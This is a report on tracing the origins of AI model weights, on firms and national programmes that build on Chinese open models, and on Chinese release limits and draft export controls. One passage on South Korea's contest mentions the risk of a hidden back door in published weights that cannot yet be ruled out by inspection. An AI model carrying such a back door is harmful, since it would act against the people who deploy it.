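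The high scores also held up much better than the middling ones when noise was added. Every pair with the same base still scored at least 0.998, but the score for two sizes of Google's Gemma fell from 0.62 to 0.03, and the score for two related Mistral models fell from 0.87 to 0.43. These two drops contradict the paper's claim that the differences between sizes are stable under noise.

Trace stayed at 0.999 or higher after quantization to 4 bits, after deletion of up to 30% of the weights, and after merging. It also stayed in that range after DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model on R1's output, but the score identified only the Qwen base and gave no information about R1. For the same reason, Trace would presumably not connect Inkling with Kimi K2.5.

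None of the 20 pairs with the same base includes a model like Ziya2, which had hundreds of billions of tokens of continued pretraining and a larger vocabulary. Such heavy training might lower a derivative's score enough to make it hard to distinguish from an independent model. Until somebody tests this, a high score is strong evidence of shared weights, but a low score is only moderate evidence against them.

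Chen and colleagues also measure subspace alignment, which compares the main directions in which the matrices stretch their input. It can distinguish models that are nearly identical by Trace. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, alignment with the base was 0.976 after training on 5,200 examples and 0.889 after training on 52,000. Alibaba's own fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B had an alignment of only 0.208 with its base.

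Alignment does not reliably measure how much a follower has added to a leader's model. Rounding the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits, without any training, lowered its alignment to 0.357. An investigator who saw only that number might conclude that a follower had trained the model heavily.

### What the test found for Yi and Llama

Chen and colleagues include Yi-6B, a smaller version of the model that started the argument over Llama in 2023. They classed it as independent before measuring anything, because a different company made it. That label is an assumption, so the paper does not prove that 01.AI trained Yi from random weights, although its scores are still measurements.

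The table compares them with other pairs and includes three older tests from the same paper. AWM matches up the layers of the two models and compares their attention weights, HuREF calculates a fingerprint from the attention weights, and PDF measures how widely the weights spread in each layer and correlates the results between the two models.

| Pair | Presumed relation | AWM | HuREF | PDF | Trace |
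|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B and Llama 2 7B | Independent | 0.007 | 0.066 | 0.890 | 0.365 |
| Yi-6B and Llama 3.1 8B | Independent | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.852 | 0.508 |
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | Independent | 0.008 | 0.385 | 0.956 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Independent | 0.006 | −0.019 | 0.952 | 0.622 |
| Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B | Same series | 0.012 | Not applicable | 0.984 | 0.451 |
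| Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version | Same base | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Yi-6B appears unrelated to Llama 2 on every test except PDF, which gives high scores to many unrelated pairs. Llama 3.1 is a useful control because Meta released it eight months after Yi-6B, so 01.AI cannot have started from it. Yi-6B resembles Llama 3.1 more closely than it resembles Llama 2. Its closest match, at 0.585, is Qwen2.5-7B, which also came out later. If 01.AI had started from Llama 2's weights, one would expect Yi-6B to resemble Llama 2 more than these later models.

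This supports 01.AI's account but does not settle the question. The test left out both the disputed model, Yi-34B, and the other possible parent, the first LLaMA. 01.AI would also have had to reshape a Llama model's matrices and train it further to turn it into Yi-6B, and Chen and colleagues did not test models that had gone through both.

In the table, HuREF gives Llama 2 and DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter model a score of 0.385, while no other presumably independent pair reaches 0.09. That is still far below the scores of known derivatives, and Trace shows nothing unusual about the pair. Tests that agree closely on clear derivatives can therefore disagree on other pairs. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this result.

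### Disputed origins

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports which suggest that developers may have fine-tuned some supposedly independent models from existing ones. One of those reports introduced a test called PDF. PDF gave a score of 0.956 to Llama 2 and DeepSeek's model and 0.952 to Llama 3.1 and Mistral, but only 0.57 to two sizes of Gemma that Google trained itself. A score of 0.95 is ordinary for two models with similar designs, so accusations that rest on PDF alone call for caution.

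Qiu and colleagues object more generally that most tests set a similarity threshold without knowing how often it produces false accusations. Their method works by sending text to the models and doesn't need their weights. It gives the suspect model and a set of candidate parents the same unfinished sentences and records how often each candidate continues them differently from the suspect. It then shuffles these results among the candidates 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce a candidate as close as the closest one. If that happens in no more than 5% of the shuffles, the method moves the closest candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

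On models from Hugging Face with up to 3 billion parameters, the method found both true ancestors among 50 candidates in 96% of cases, and the lists it returned contained 2.1 models on average. The other 48 candidates were unrelated models picked at random. On Hugging Face, a tested model also has siblings, which are other fine-tuned versions of the same base, and these would resemble it too.

Similarity between two models cannot show which came first, because it is the same in both directions. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using a third model from the same family as a "witness". Each model can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its weights. Suppose a parent has two fine-tuned children that moved away from it by equal distances in unrelated directions. Seen from the parent, the two children are 90 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0. Seen from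 one child, the parent and the other child are 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of about 0.71. Of two related models, the one with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

In general, if $\rho$ is the cosine at the parent and $\lambda$ is the length of the child's move divided by the length of the witness's, the cosine at the child is

$$\frac{\lambda - \rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1 - 2\lambda\rho}}$$

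The cosine at the child is larger than $\rho$ whenever $\rho$ is less than half of $\lambda$. So the rule can fail when a lightly trained child and a heavily trained witness moved in similar directions. If the child moved a fifth as far as the witness and $\rho$ is 0.15, the cosine at the child is about 0.05, and the rule would mistake the child for the parent.

Such cases seem to be rare. On 176 language models from 16 families, the method chose the right parent in 95.3% of pairs. Li and colleagues used uploaders' declarations on Hugging Face as the correct answers, so some of the remaining 4.7% could be mistakes in the declarations rather than in the test. Researchers need the declarations to find out whether a test works, but they would need the test to find out whether the declarations are true.

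Some followers offer their models only through an API, so outsiders cannot compare the weights. Ogawa and colleagues try to reconstruct family trees from the probabilities that such a service reports. Fine-tuning makes a model assign a higher probability to the text it trained on, and its descendants inherit this effect. A model therefore assigns a higher probability to its parent's training text as well as its own, while the parent shows no such effect for the child's text. The researchers built 25 small family trees and tested the method with the original training examples. It identified the right parent 74% of the time, against about 17% for guessing among seven models. For this test, they needed to know the family's base model, every member and every task used in the training. A company that audits a contractor might have this information, but an outsider who suspects a rival's product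 would not.

A developer accused of building on another company's model can answer with its checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, which outsiders lack. A model trained from random weights produces gibberish at its earliest checkpoints and gradually learns to write, whereas one built on another company's model can already write at its first checkpoint. If 01.AI kept the early checkpoints of Yi-34B, publishing them would be better evidence of the model's origin than any comparison of the finished weights.

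## Companies and national programmes that build on Chinese weights

In November 2023 a programmer recognised the architecture of Meta's Llama in the files of Yi-34B, a Chinese model. In March 2026 programmers found DeepSeek's name in the files of Japan's largest language model. By then, followers outside China were using Chinese models in all the ways Chinese developers had used Llama. Some trained the weights further, and others borrowed a design or used a model's output as training data.

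### Harvey's legal model

Harvey, an American company that sells AI software to law firms, had for years passed its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 20 August 2026 it announced its own model, Tenet, which it described as Moonshot's Kimi K3 with further training. Harvey carried out that training with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

That training was reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal jobs. In each job, the model gets a folder of client documents and a short request like one a law-firm partner might write, and must produce a finished memo or contract. Another model grades the result against an expert's checklist of about 50 points. Harvey tried several graders and chose Kimi K2.6, which is also a Moonshot model. Harvey trained LoRA corrections to K3's weights, the technique Cui's team used on the first LLaMA.

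Harvey's adaptation run used about 150 Nvidia B300 processors for two months, or some 220,000 processor-hours. Meta used about a million processor-hours to pretrain the largest LLaMA, but on A100s, which are several times slower. Harvey's run therefore probably used about as much computing capacity as Meta's whole pretraining run. Moonshot released K3 only in July, so either Harvey had early access or the two months include work on an earlier model.

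On Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark, where a task counts only if the work meets every point on the checklist, Tenet completed 19.7% of tasks and the original K3 completed 10.8%. Fireworks AI puts the cost per task at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for K3. Fireworks also reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0% on an outside test of corporate legal work. But according to Harvey's appendix, K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in its own harness (the software that gives a model its files and tools), so more than half of the gain came from the harness and 6.5 points came from the training. The reported two-point gain on contract work is one extra task out of 50.

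Harvey says it uses open weights because they cost less per token and let law firms own specialised models. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* points out that OpenAI has a stake in Harvey, which is now trying to replace OpenAI's models. K3's ability may explain why Harvey picked it over other open models. Moonshot AI cites an outside run of the same legal benchmark in which K3 came first with 26.7%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 14.2%. Harvey reports only 10.8% for K3, so scores on this benchmark depend heavily on who runs it and how.

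Besides Moonshot's model, Harvey has fine-tuned Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to review documents in company takeovers and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to search a law firm's past work. Fine-tuning GLM-5.2 raised the share of checklist points it met from 46.1% to 60.1%. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, Harvey could use the same 1,750 jobs to adapt another base. Three Chinese suppliers would not help if Washington barred all Chinese weights. Harvey still calls Tenet a research preview, so its customers would not yet notice a ban.

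### Rakuten, Abeja and Sea-Lion

Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026 and called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model (Rakuten, 2026). GENIAC, a programme of Japan's economy ministry and the public research agency NEDO, funded part of its training. The announcement credits "the best from the open source community" and Rakuten's own bilingual data, but neither it nor the model card (Rakuten, 2026) names a base model. The model card lists 671 billion parameters, of which the model uses 37 billion for each token.

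Those are the dimensions of DeepSeek V3. According to Coinlive, users then found the label "deepseek_v3" in config.json, the file that tells software how to assemble the network. The Yi dispute is a reason for care here, since such a label identifies an architecture and not the origin of the weights. But Rakuten described the model as fine-tuned, and a company that had pretrained 671 billion parameters from scratch would almost certainly have said so in the announcement. Rakuten very likely started from DeepSeek's weights. Both models are public, so anyone with enough storage could settle the matter by comparing their weights.

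Rakuten had been more open before. Its model history says that its 7-billion-parameter model of 2024 started from the weights of the French developer Mistral. The change was most likely due to embarrassment over using a Chinese base in a project that Japanese taxpayers helped fund. Rakuten's first announcement of version 3.0, in TelecomTV's *Rakuten unveils Japan’s largest high-performance AI model*, had praised the benefits of "developing models in-house". It reported a score of 8.88 on a Japanese conversation test, against 8.67 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison left out DeepSeek V3, the model needed to show what Rakuten's training had added.

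Abeja, another Japanese company with GENIAC funding, built ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Under the plan published by NEDO, Abeja would continue pretraining one model with fewer than 50 billion parameters and one with fewer than 10 billion, then fine-tune both for business tasks. A later NEDO sheet adds training in long documents, planning and the use of software tools, so that companies can run the model on their own machines for critical work. Abeja therefore needed a capable base of modest size, and Alibaba publishes many. In Rakuten's comparison, Abeja's model scored 8.04, ahead of a Japanese model from Stockmark that is three times its size and scored 7.48.

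Japan's programme evidently allows Chinese base models. Another NEDO sheet lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family as the starting point for a model from Asilla that recognises incidents in security-camera footage. The company plans to continue the pretraining on data from 8 million recordings.

Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also starts from Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The article argues that countries without frontier laboratories must build on someone else's model, increasingly a Chinese one. "Must" is too strong for Japan, where Rakuten has trained a small model from scratch, but it is fair for the largest models.

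### Inkling and the spread of DeepSeek's design

According to Global Times, Hugging Face's August 2026 report names Thinking Machines' Inkling as an example of American models above 100 billion parameters that either build on Chinese models or use artifacts from Chinese laboratories. These are very different kinds of dependence, but a summary by baeke.info (2026) does not distinguish between them and describes most American releases of that size as built on top of Chinese models.

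Inkling is one of the models that use artifacts. Thinking Machines pretrained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion per token, so the formula $6ND$ gives about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations, roughly 20 times as many as the largest LLaMA. DeepSeek's or Moonshot's weights would also be awkward to fit into its network. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) explains that Inkling replaces the usual rotary embeddings with a learned measure of the distance between tokens, which needs an extra matrix in every attention layer. Inkling also adds small convolutions that blend each token with the tokens just before it.

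The part that Thinking Machines did copy, and credits to DeepSeek V3, is the mixture-of-experts design. Each such layer has 256 "experts", blocks of weights that specialise during training. A router gives every expert a score for each token, and the model uses the six best along with two that are always on. If the router starts to favour a few experts, they get most of the training and the rest go to waste. Developers used to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but this competes with the aim of predicting the next token. DeepSeek's method instead gives each expert a bias $b_i$ next to its score $s_i$, and picks the six experts with the highest

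$$s_i + b_i$$

After each step, the training program lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. An expert with a score of 0.60 and a bias of −0.05 then loses its place to one with a score of 0.57 and no bias. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the scores alone determine how much each one contributes to the output. DeepSeek has published this method, so others could keep using it even if DeepSeek ended its releases.

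Thinking Machines also took its first fine-tuning data from Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models. A newly pretrained model only continues the text it is given, and reinforcement learning works poorly until the model can attempt an answer. The company says that most of the computing went into reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks, and that the initial fine-tuning took a small fraction. The launch post names Kimi, but the model card, Thinking Machines' *Inkling*, says only that some of the training data was synthetic. The company could have used another open model or paid people to write examples instead, so it depended little on Kimi.

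### South Korea's rule on training from scratch

South Korea has tried to keep foreign weights out of its national models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to compete for computing power and funding. The budget was 213.6 billion won and the target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Dong-Ilbo's *네이버 탈락시킨 ‘프롬 스크래치’ 잣대··· 기술 효율보다 독자성 택한 과기부* (2026). The call for entries excluded derivatives made by fine-tuning foreign models and accepted only Korean models whose developers had done everything from design to pretraining. It had no rule on whether a team could borrow a design or use a ready-made component.

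Both questions came up within days of the first models' release. On 1 January 2026 critics accused Upstage of copying its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu. The next day Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented evidence that the company had trained the model itself. Developers then examined the other entries and found that Naver Cloud's model contained the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen, the component that turns an image into lists of numbers the language model can process.

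On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for using Qwen's encoder weights unchanged. Officials said a team could use open-source work but had to prove that it had reset the weights and retrained them on data it had obtained itself. Naver answered that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played a small part, but the ministry refused to consider this because the evaluation had already begun. *1차 평가 네이버 탈락 '이변'…2차선 '독자성' 더 따진다* (박, 2026) reports that NC AI was the only team to fail on points. Evaluators also criticised Upstage, and to some extent SK Telecom, for not citing open-source work, but let both through.

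The ministry's line matches the distinction between architecture and derivative models. By that test the models in dispute come out as follows.

| Model | Taken from another developer | Contains another developer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | Llama's architecture | No, by 01.AI's account |
| Solar Open 100B | Design, according to its critics | No, by Upstage's account |
| Inkling | Part of DeepSeek V3's design, data from Kimi K2.5 and others | No |
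| Naver Cloud's entry | Qwen's vision encoder | Yes, in one component |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | DeepSeek V3's architecture | Very probably |
| Abeja's models | Qwen's weights | Yes |
| Tenet | Kimi K3's weights | Yes |

The test is clear, but it had a perverse effect on the contest. All three winners entered text-only models, which need no vision encoder. Naver lost its place because it tried to build a model that could also handle images and sound from the start.

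Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, called the disqualification regrettable. He thinks a model's intelligence lies in how well its network combines text, images and sound, and that the ministry should keep its criteria flexible. Dong-A Ilbo defends strictness by comparing models to weapons, where a single American screw can give Washington a say over exports. The comparison is weak because a copy of the weights on Naver's servers works without anyone's permission. The risk of a hidden back door, which the newspaper also raises about open-source code, is a better argument. Nobody can yet inspect billions of weights well enough to rule one out.

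Some Korean developers thought the rule was too lenient. In ZDNet Korea's *외부 칩·OS 쓴 삼성폰도 독자 제품…AI 독자성, '기여도'에 달렸다* (2026), Lim Jung-hwan, head of the start-up Motif Technologies, asked who would accept a model as Korean if it copied Llama 3's structure exactly and was retrained from scratch. 서 reports in *참고는 가능"…타협안 내놓은 정부* that an anonymous executive claimed all five original teams seemed to have started from Chinese architectures. If so, a strict rule on design would have disqualified all of them.

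Officials filling the place left by Naver's removal still required applicants to pretrain their own models, and asked for evidence that included loss logs. A loss log records a model's prediction error throughout training. With a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, a network with random weights starts near the error of random guessing, $\ln 64{,}000 \approx 11$, and improves quickly at first. A network that started from another model's trained weights would begin far lower, usually around 2 or 3. A dishonest team could forge a log, but it would also have to produce matching checkpoints.

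### Who could have trained their own base

Naver could have avoided using Qwen's encoder, which was convenient but ended up hurting the company. It had already built its own language model, and in September 2026 it won a separate state contract for a cybersecurity model. For that project it plans to use 4,000 of its own Nvidia B200 processors, compared with at most 256 from the government, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

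The Next Web puts Harvey's value at $15.5 billion, so it could probably have paid for a modest base model, but it had little reason to. A legal company's advantage lies in its tasks and its experts' checklists, and general pretraining would have given Harvey a weaker version of something it could download. Even a company whose business is models faces this problem. Thinking Machines built Inkling in less than nine months, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By the company's own figures, Inkling roughly matched Kimi K2.5, which Cursor had been building on since at least March. GLM-5.2 beat Inkling 82.7% to 63.8% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and 40.1% to 29.7% on a test of expert knowledge.

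Rakuten might have been able to pretrain its own model at nearly the scale of Rakuten AI 3.0, though probably not one as good as DeepSeek's. SK Telecom's entry in the Korean contest has 519 billion parameters, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), so a large Asian company with state support can pretrain at close to that scale. Asilla needs an existing base model, because a model cannot learn language from 8 million security recordings. If Qwen were unavailable, Asilla would have to look for another.

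Rakuten and Abeja could download their base models at almost no cost, but the Korean government's plans suggest how much a country would have to spend to match the best Chinese open models itself. In August the ministry cut the field to LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, eliminating Motif, which had taken the vacant place, despite its strong results on global benchmarks (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It is due to choose two finalists in February 2027. But the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said in October that giving each team about 1,000 processors would not close the gap. A separate programme, due to start in March 2027 (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*), will have 4.7 trillion won of public money, 22 times the contest's original budget, and Ryu wants private investors to match it. Asked whether the goal was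 too high, he told reporters that competing as equals with the American giants was unrealistic, but that Korea could aim to come close to China's top open models (안 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). Ryu was defending a budget, so the sum is as much a negotiating figure as an estimate.

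## What happened when developers stopped or limited releases

South Korea's planned spending of 4.7 trillion won would, among other things, let it do without foreign weights. The value of that independence depends on how followers fare when a leader stops publishing, which has happened several times since 2024. Each case is a natural experiment, because it changed conditions for some followers at a roughly known date without a researcher arranging it. In most cases the effect is hard to isolate, because other developers released new models in the same months.

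| Case | What ended | Who depended on it | What they turned to | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Microsoft deleted the files | Users who had just downloaded them, hosting companies | Copies of the same weights | A day or two |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024 | Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages | Makers of image software and fine-tuned versions | Copies of the same weights | Days |
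| Llama, April 2025 to August 2026 | New weights from Meta | Developers of Llama derivatives | Mostly Qwen, also Google's models | Many had already moved |
| Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5-Turbo, spring 2026 | Alibaba and Z.ai kept the weights | Followers waiting for an upgrade | DeepSeek V4, Moonshot's Kimi models | Weeks |
| Zhipu's US trade listing, January 2025 | Unlicensed American exports to Zhipu | Nobody who only used its weights | The same weights | No interruption |
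| China's draft controls, October 2026 | Unregistered export of the most capable models | Followers of the largest Chinese models | No substitute so far | Releases continued within a week |

### Deleted files

In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of chat models, and took it down about a day later. The team said it had skipped Microsoft's mandatory pre-release toxicity test, which checks how readily a model writes abusive text. Microsoft was a follower in this case, since the largest WizardLM-2 model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B from the French company Mistral.

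The deletion of WizardLM-2 had little effect because users had already downloaded the files, and they soon put copies back on Hugging Face. Hosting companies also went on selling access to the largest model, which was lawful because Microsoft had released it under the irrevocable Apache 2.0 licence. The team promised to restore the official version after the test but never did. Followers therefore lost only any later models the team would have released. Even that loss is hard to detect, because Meta released Llama 3 the same week and gave them a newer base.

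In late August 2024, the American company Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages without a public explanation, removing its files for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator it had published in October 2022. Thousands of hobbyists and companies had fine-tuned the model, often with LoRA. Programs that downloaded it from Runway's address, including examples in widely used tutorials, immediately stopped working.

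The fine-tuned versions were more vulnerable because LoRA adapters need their base model, and they would have become useless if every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 had vanished. But volunteers uploaded the same weights under a new account within days, and most developers could repair their programs by changing one line. Followers who wanted a stronger model could already use Flux, which Black Forest Labs had published at the beginning of that month.

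Both cases were easy for followers because the models had permissive licences and many users, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits on a memory stick. Today's largest Chinese models are harder to keep and run. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 2.78 trillion parameters takes up about 1.4 terabytes, and running it needs a rack of expensive processors. Few hobbyists will keep such a file in case the developer deletes it, but hosting companies and large customers will. Copies would therefore survive, but fewer people and companies would hold them, and most would be firms with lawyers. A legal order would then probably work better than it did against the first LLaMA.

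### Developers that stopped publishing

Meta's withdrawal should be the most informative case, because Llama was once the most popular family of open language models. Meta last released a Llama model in April 2025. A year later it introduced a successor, Muse Spark, but did not release the weights. It next released open weights in August 2026, with Muse Glimmer, so a follower that would build only on Meta's weights had to wait sixteen months for new ones.

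Very few followers seem to have waited for another Llama release. Counts on Hugging Face show that they had been moving to Qwen while Meta was still publishing, so there is no clean earlier period for comparison. There is also no clear date for the change, because nobody outside Meta could know in April 2025 that the latest Llama would be the last. Followers therefore left over many months and for several reasons, including the quality of the alternatives. The case shows that a whole ecosystem can change leaders without a visible pause in new derivative models, but not what would have happened if Qwen had not existed.

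Chinese developers were the next to limit releases. In spring 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as services on its own cloud, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed this to financial pressure. Chinese laboratories have far less capital than American ones. By its count, Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. An open model brings attention and foreign users, but anyone can sell access to it, so its developer has to compete with companies that paid nothing for the training. The newsletter expected laboratories to keep publishing smaller models and charge for their best ones, and thought that even a spectacular open release of DeepSeek V4 would not change this.

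DeepSeek released V4 openly in April, and Moonshot also published new weights. Z.ai's closure covered only one product, and by July its open GLM-5.2 was by some measures the best open model in the world, according to Transpacifica. Transpacifica also concluded that Alibaba had made a business decision and was not following a government order. Followers who had hoped to build on Qwen3.6-Plus had to wait only weeks for another large Chinese base.

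Alibaba alternated between releasing and withholding weights. By October it had published an open version of its flagship Qwen3.8-Max, which the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026) lists among the open models with more than 2 trillion parameters. In November it again withheld the weights of its newest flagship, evidently Qwen4-Max. At the start of December it released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, a much smaller model in the same family.

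How much a closed release affects a follower depends on the size of model it wants. Alibaba still releases open Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters, the size that Abeja and Harvey used as bases. A company that wants a base with a trillion parameters or more, as Cursor did, has to look to DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai whenever Alibaba keeps its flagship closed. So far at least one of those three has offered a suitable model.

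DeepSeek has since attached conditions to its own releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a policy dated December 2026 under which the company sorts each new model into one of three tiers. It compares the model with the strongest existing open-weight models and with the best models of any kind, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must test the model without the filters that its website and API add, because a follower would run it that way.

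| The model's capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | May go ahead |
| Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model | Further analysis, safeguards and approval |
| At the global frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below DeepSeek's "red lines" |

Because the bar is relative to existing open models, one developer's release can loosen the conditions on another's. If Moonshot publishes a model that is better at finding software flaws than any earlier open model, DeepSeek's next release may fall into the lowest tier for cyberattacks when it would otherwise have needed approval. The bar will rarely move down, since published weights stay in circulation.

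The conditions should matter little to a follower such as Harvey, since a model can improve at contract work without becoming more dangerous in any of the four areas. They are more likely to affect coding companies, because models that get better at writing programs also tend to get better at attacking them. DeepSeek set the policy itself and decides what counts as a sufficient margin. It says it remains committed to open weights, and as far as is publicly known, it has not yet held back a model under these rules.

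### China's draft export controls

A government can limit releases by several leading developers at once. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalogue of controlled exports (商务部, 2026). Exporters may not send technologies on the catalogue's prohibited list abroad, and they need a licence for those on its restricted list.

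The "core technology" of a large model would go on the restricted list if the model passes any one of three tests:

- its training took at least $10^{26}$ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

ChinaTalk (2026) explains that core technology in the draft includes the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture design and methods for training or running the model more efficiently. Under a separate item, exporters could not send abroad a model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". They would need a licence for one trained on "important data", a broader category of information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked.

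Accounts differ on how these conditions combine, but a large model probably needs a licence whatever its developer trained it on. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) treats the size and capability tests as alternatives, and the data test as a separate item with its own exceptions. One exception covers models for which important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that the developer also meets several safety conditions. ChinaTalk also reads the size and capability tests as alternatives. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times instead describes restrictions on models that were trained on important data and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten rank, which would exempt a model of any size that was not trained on such data. That description is one sentence in a news story, so the two detailed readings of the annex are better evidence.

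#### What each test would catch

The figure of $10^{26}$ operations comes from American policy. Joe Biden's executive order of 2023 used it, as did a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights that Washington rescinded that May. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 is thought to have reached it, according to ChinaTalk, which cites Epoch AI's estimate of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ for the largest. The formula $6ND$ shows how far away the limit is. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, as its name indicates, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which it uses 95 billion for each token. Its pretraining would pass the limit only after

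$$\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times (95 \times 10^{9})} \approx 1.75 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens}$$

or 175 trillion, about four times as many as Thinking Machines used for Inkling. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and this test will probably catch nothing for some time.

ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models since mid-2024 that meet the parameter test's threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Counting parameters suits mixture-of-experts models because a count of operations understates their size. But the test is easy to get around, because developers choose how many parameters their models have. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, is under the limit, and a laboratory could stop at 1.9 trillion to avoid the paperwork. It would be hard to stay under the limit for long, though. Alibaba announced in September that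 it plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft refers to evaluations by leading Chinese and foreign testing organisations and to data from large platforms, but doesn't name a ranking. It counts a high place in overall performance, specialised skill, number of calls, safety or training efficiency. Results from Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers, show how much the choice of ranking matters. IT之家 (2026) reported that no Chinese model made Arena's overall top twenty in the week of 16 to 22 November. The highest, Kimi K3, was 22nd, but Qwen4-Max was ninth in the ranking for web-page programming.

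In the last full week of November, the four most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many different models, were all Chinese, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 alone handled 100 trillion tokens, more than the other eight listed models combined, according to 經濟通's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026). Flash models are the cheap, quick members of a family. Read literally, the draft could require a licence for a light model because it is popular, but not for a more capable one with fewer than 2 trillion parameters and fewer customers.

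#### Exemptions and automatic licences

The draft does not apply to technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Kimi K3 and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max are therefore exempt despite their size, but ERNIE 5.0 is not, because Baidu never published its weights. A follower that built on K3, as Harvey did, can keep using it.

A future model is not in the public domain until its developer publishes it, so publication could be a controlled export. The ministry has promised "automatic licensing" for such cases, which Global Times reports would let exports proceed once the exporter has registered them. If the ministry keeps to that, a Chinese laboratory would only have to file some forms and perhaps wait a few days before a release. But it would have to tell the government first, and officials could stop granting licences automatically.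 Under the catalogue, they might be able to hold up a release just by changing a procedure, whereas today they would need a new rule.

The exemption also seems to cover only part of a model. The training code and methods that laboratories usually keep private are core technology too, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that a company must consider whether it is handing over any of them separately. If Moonshot published a successor to K3 and then used unpublished software to help an American partner train it further, the weights would already be exempt, but the software might need a licence.

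The draft would not restrict access through an API, an app or a website. A foreign company could still query a restricted model and train its own model on the answers, as far as the developer's terms allow. Installing the model on a customer's servers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. This gives laboratories already tempted to keep their best models closed for commercial reasons another small reason to do so.

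#### Registration and the months after the draft

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies. This applies if it transfers ownership abroad, licenses the technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Exports already under way on that day also count. The company must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and it noted that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. Registration is not a licence, and the company itself must judge whether its technology falls under the draft.

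In the first reported cases, registration did not block releases. On 22 October, a social media account of the state broadcaster wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The account was trying to calm fears that China was closing itself off, so it had good reason to choose favorable examples. Still, both companies completed the process within six days of the announcement, although officials could have used registration to slow them down.

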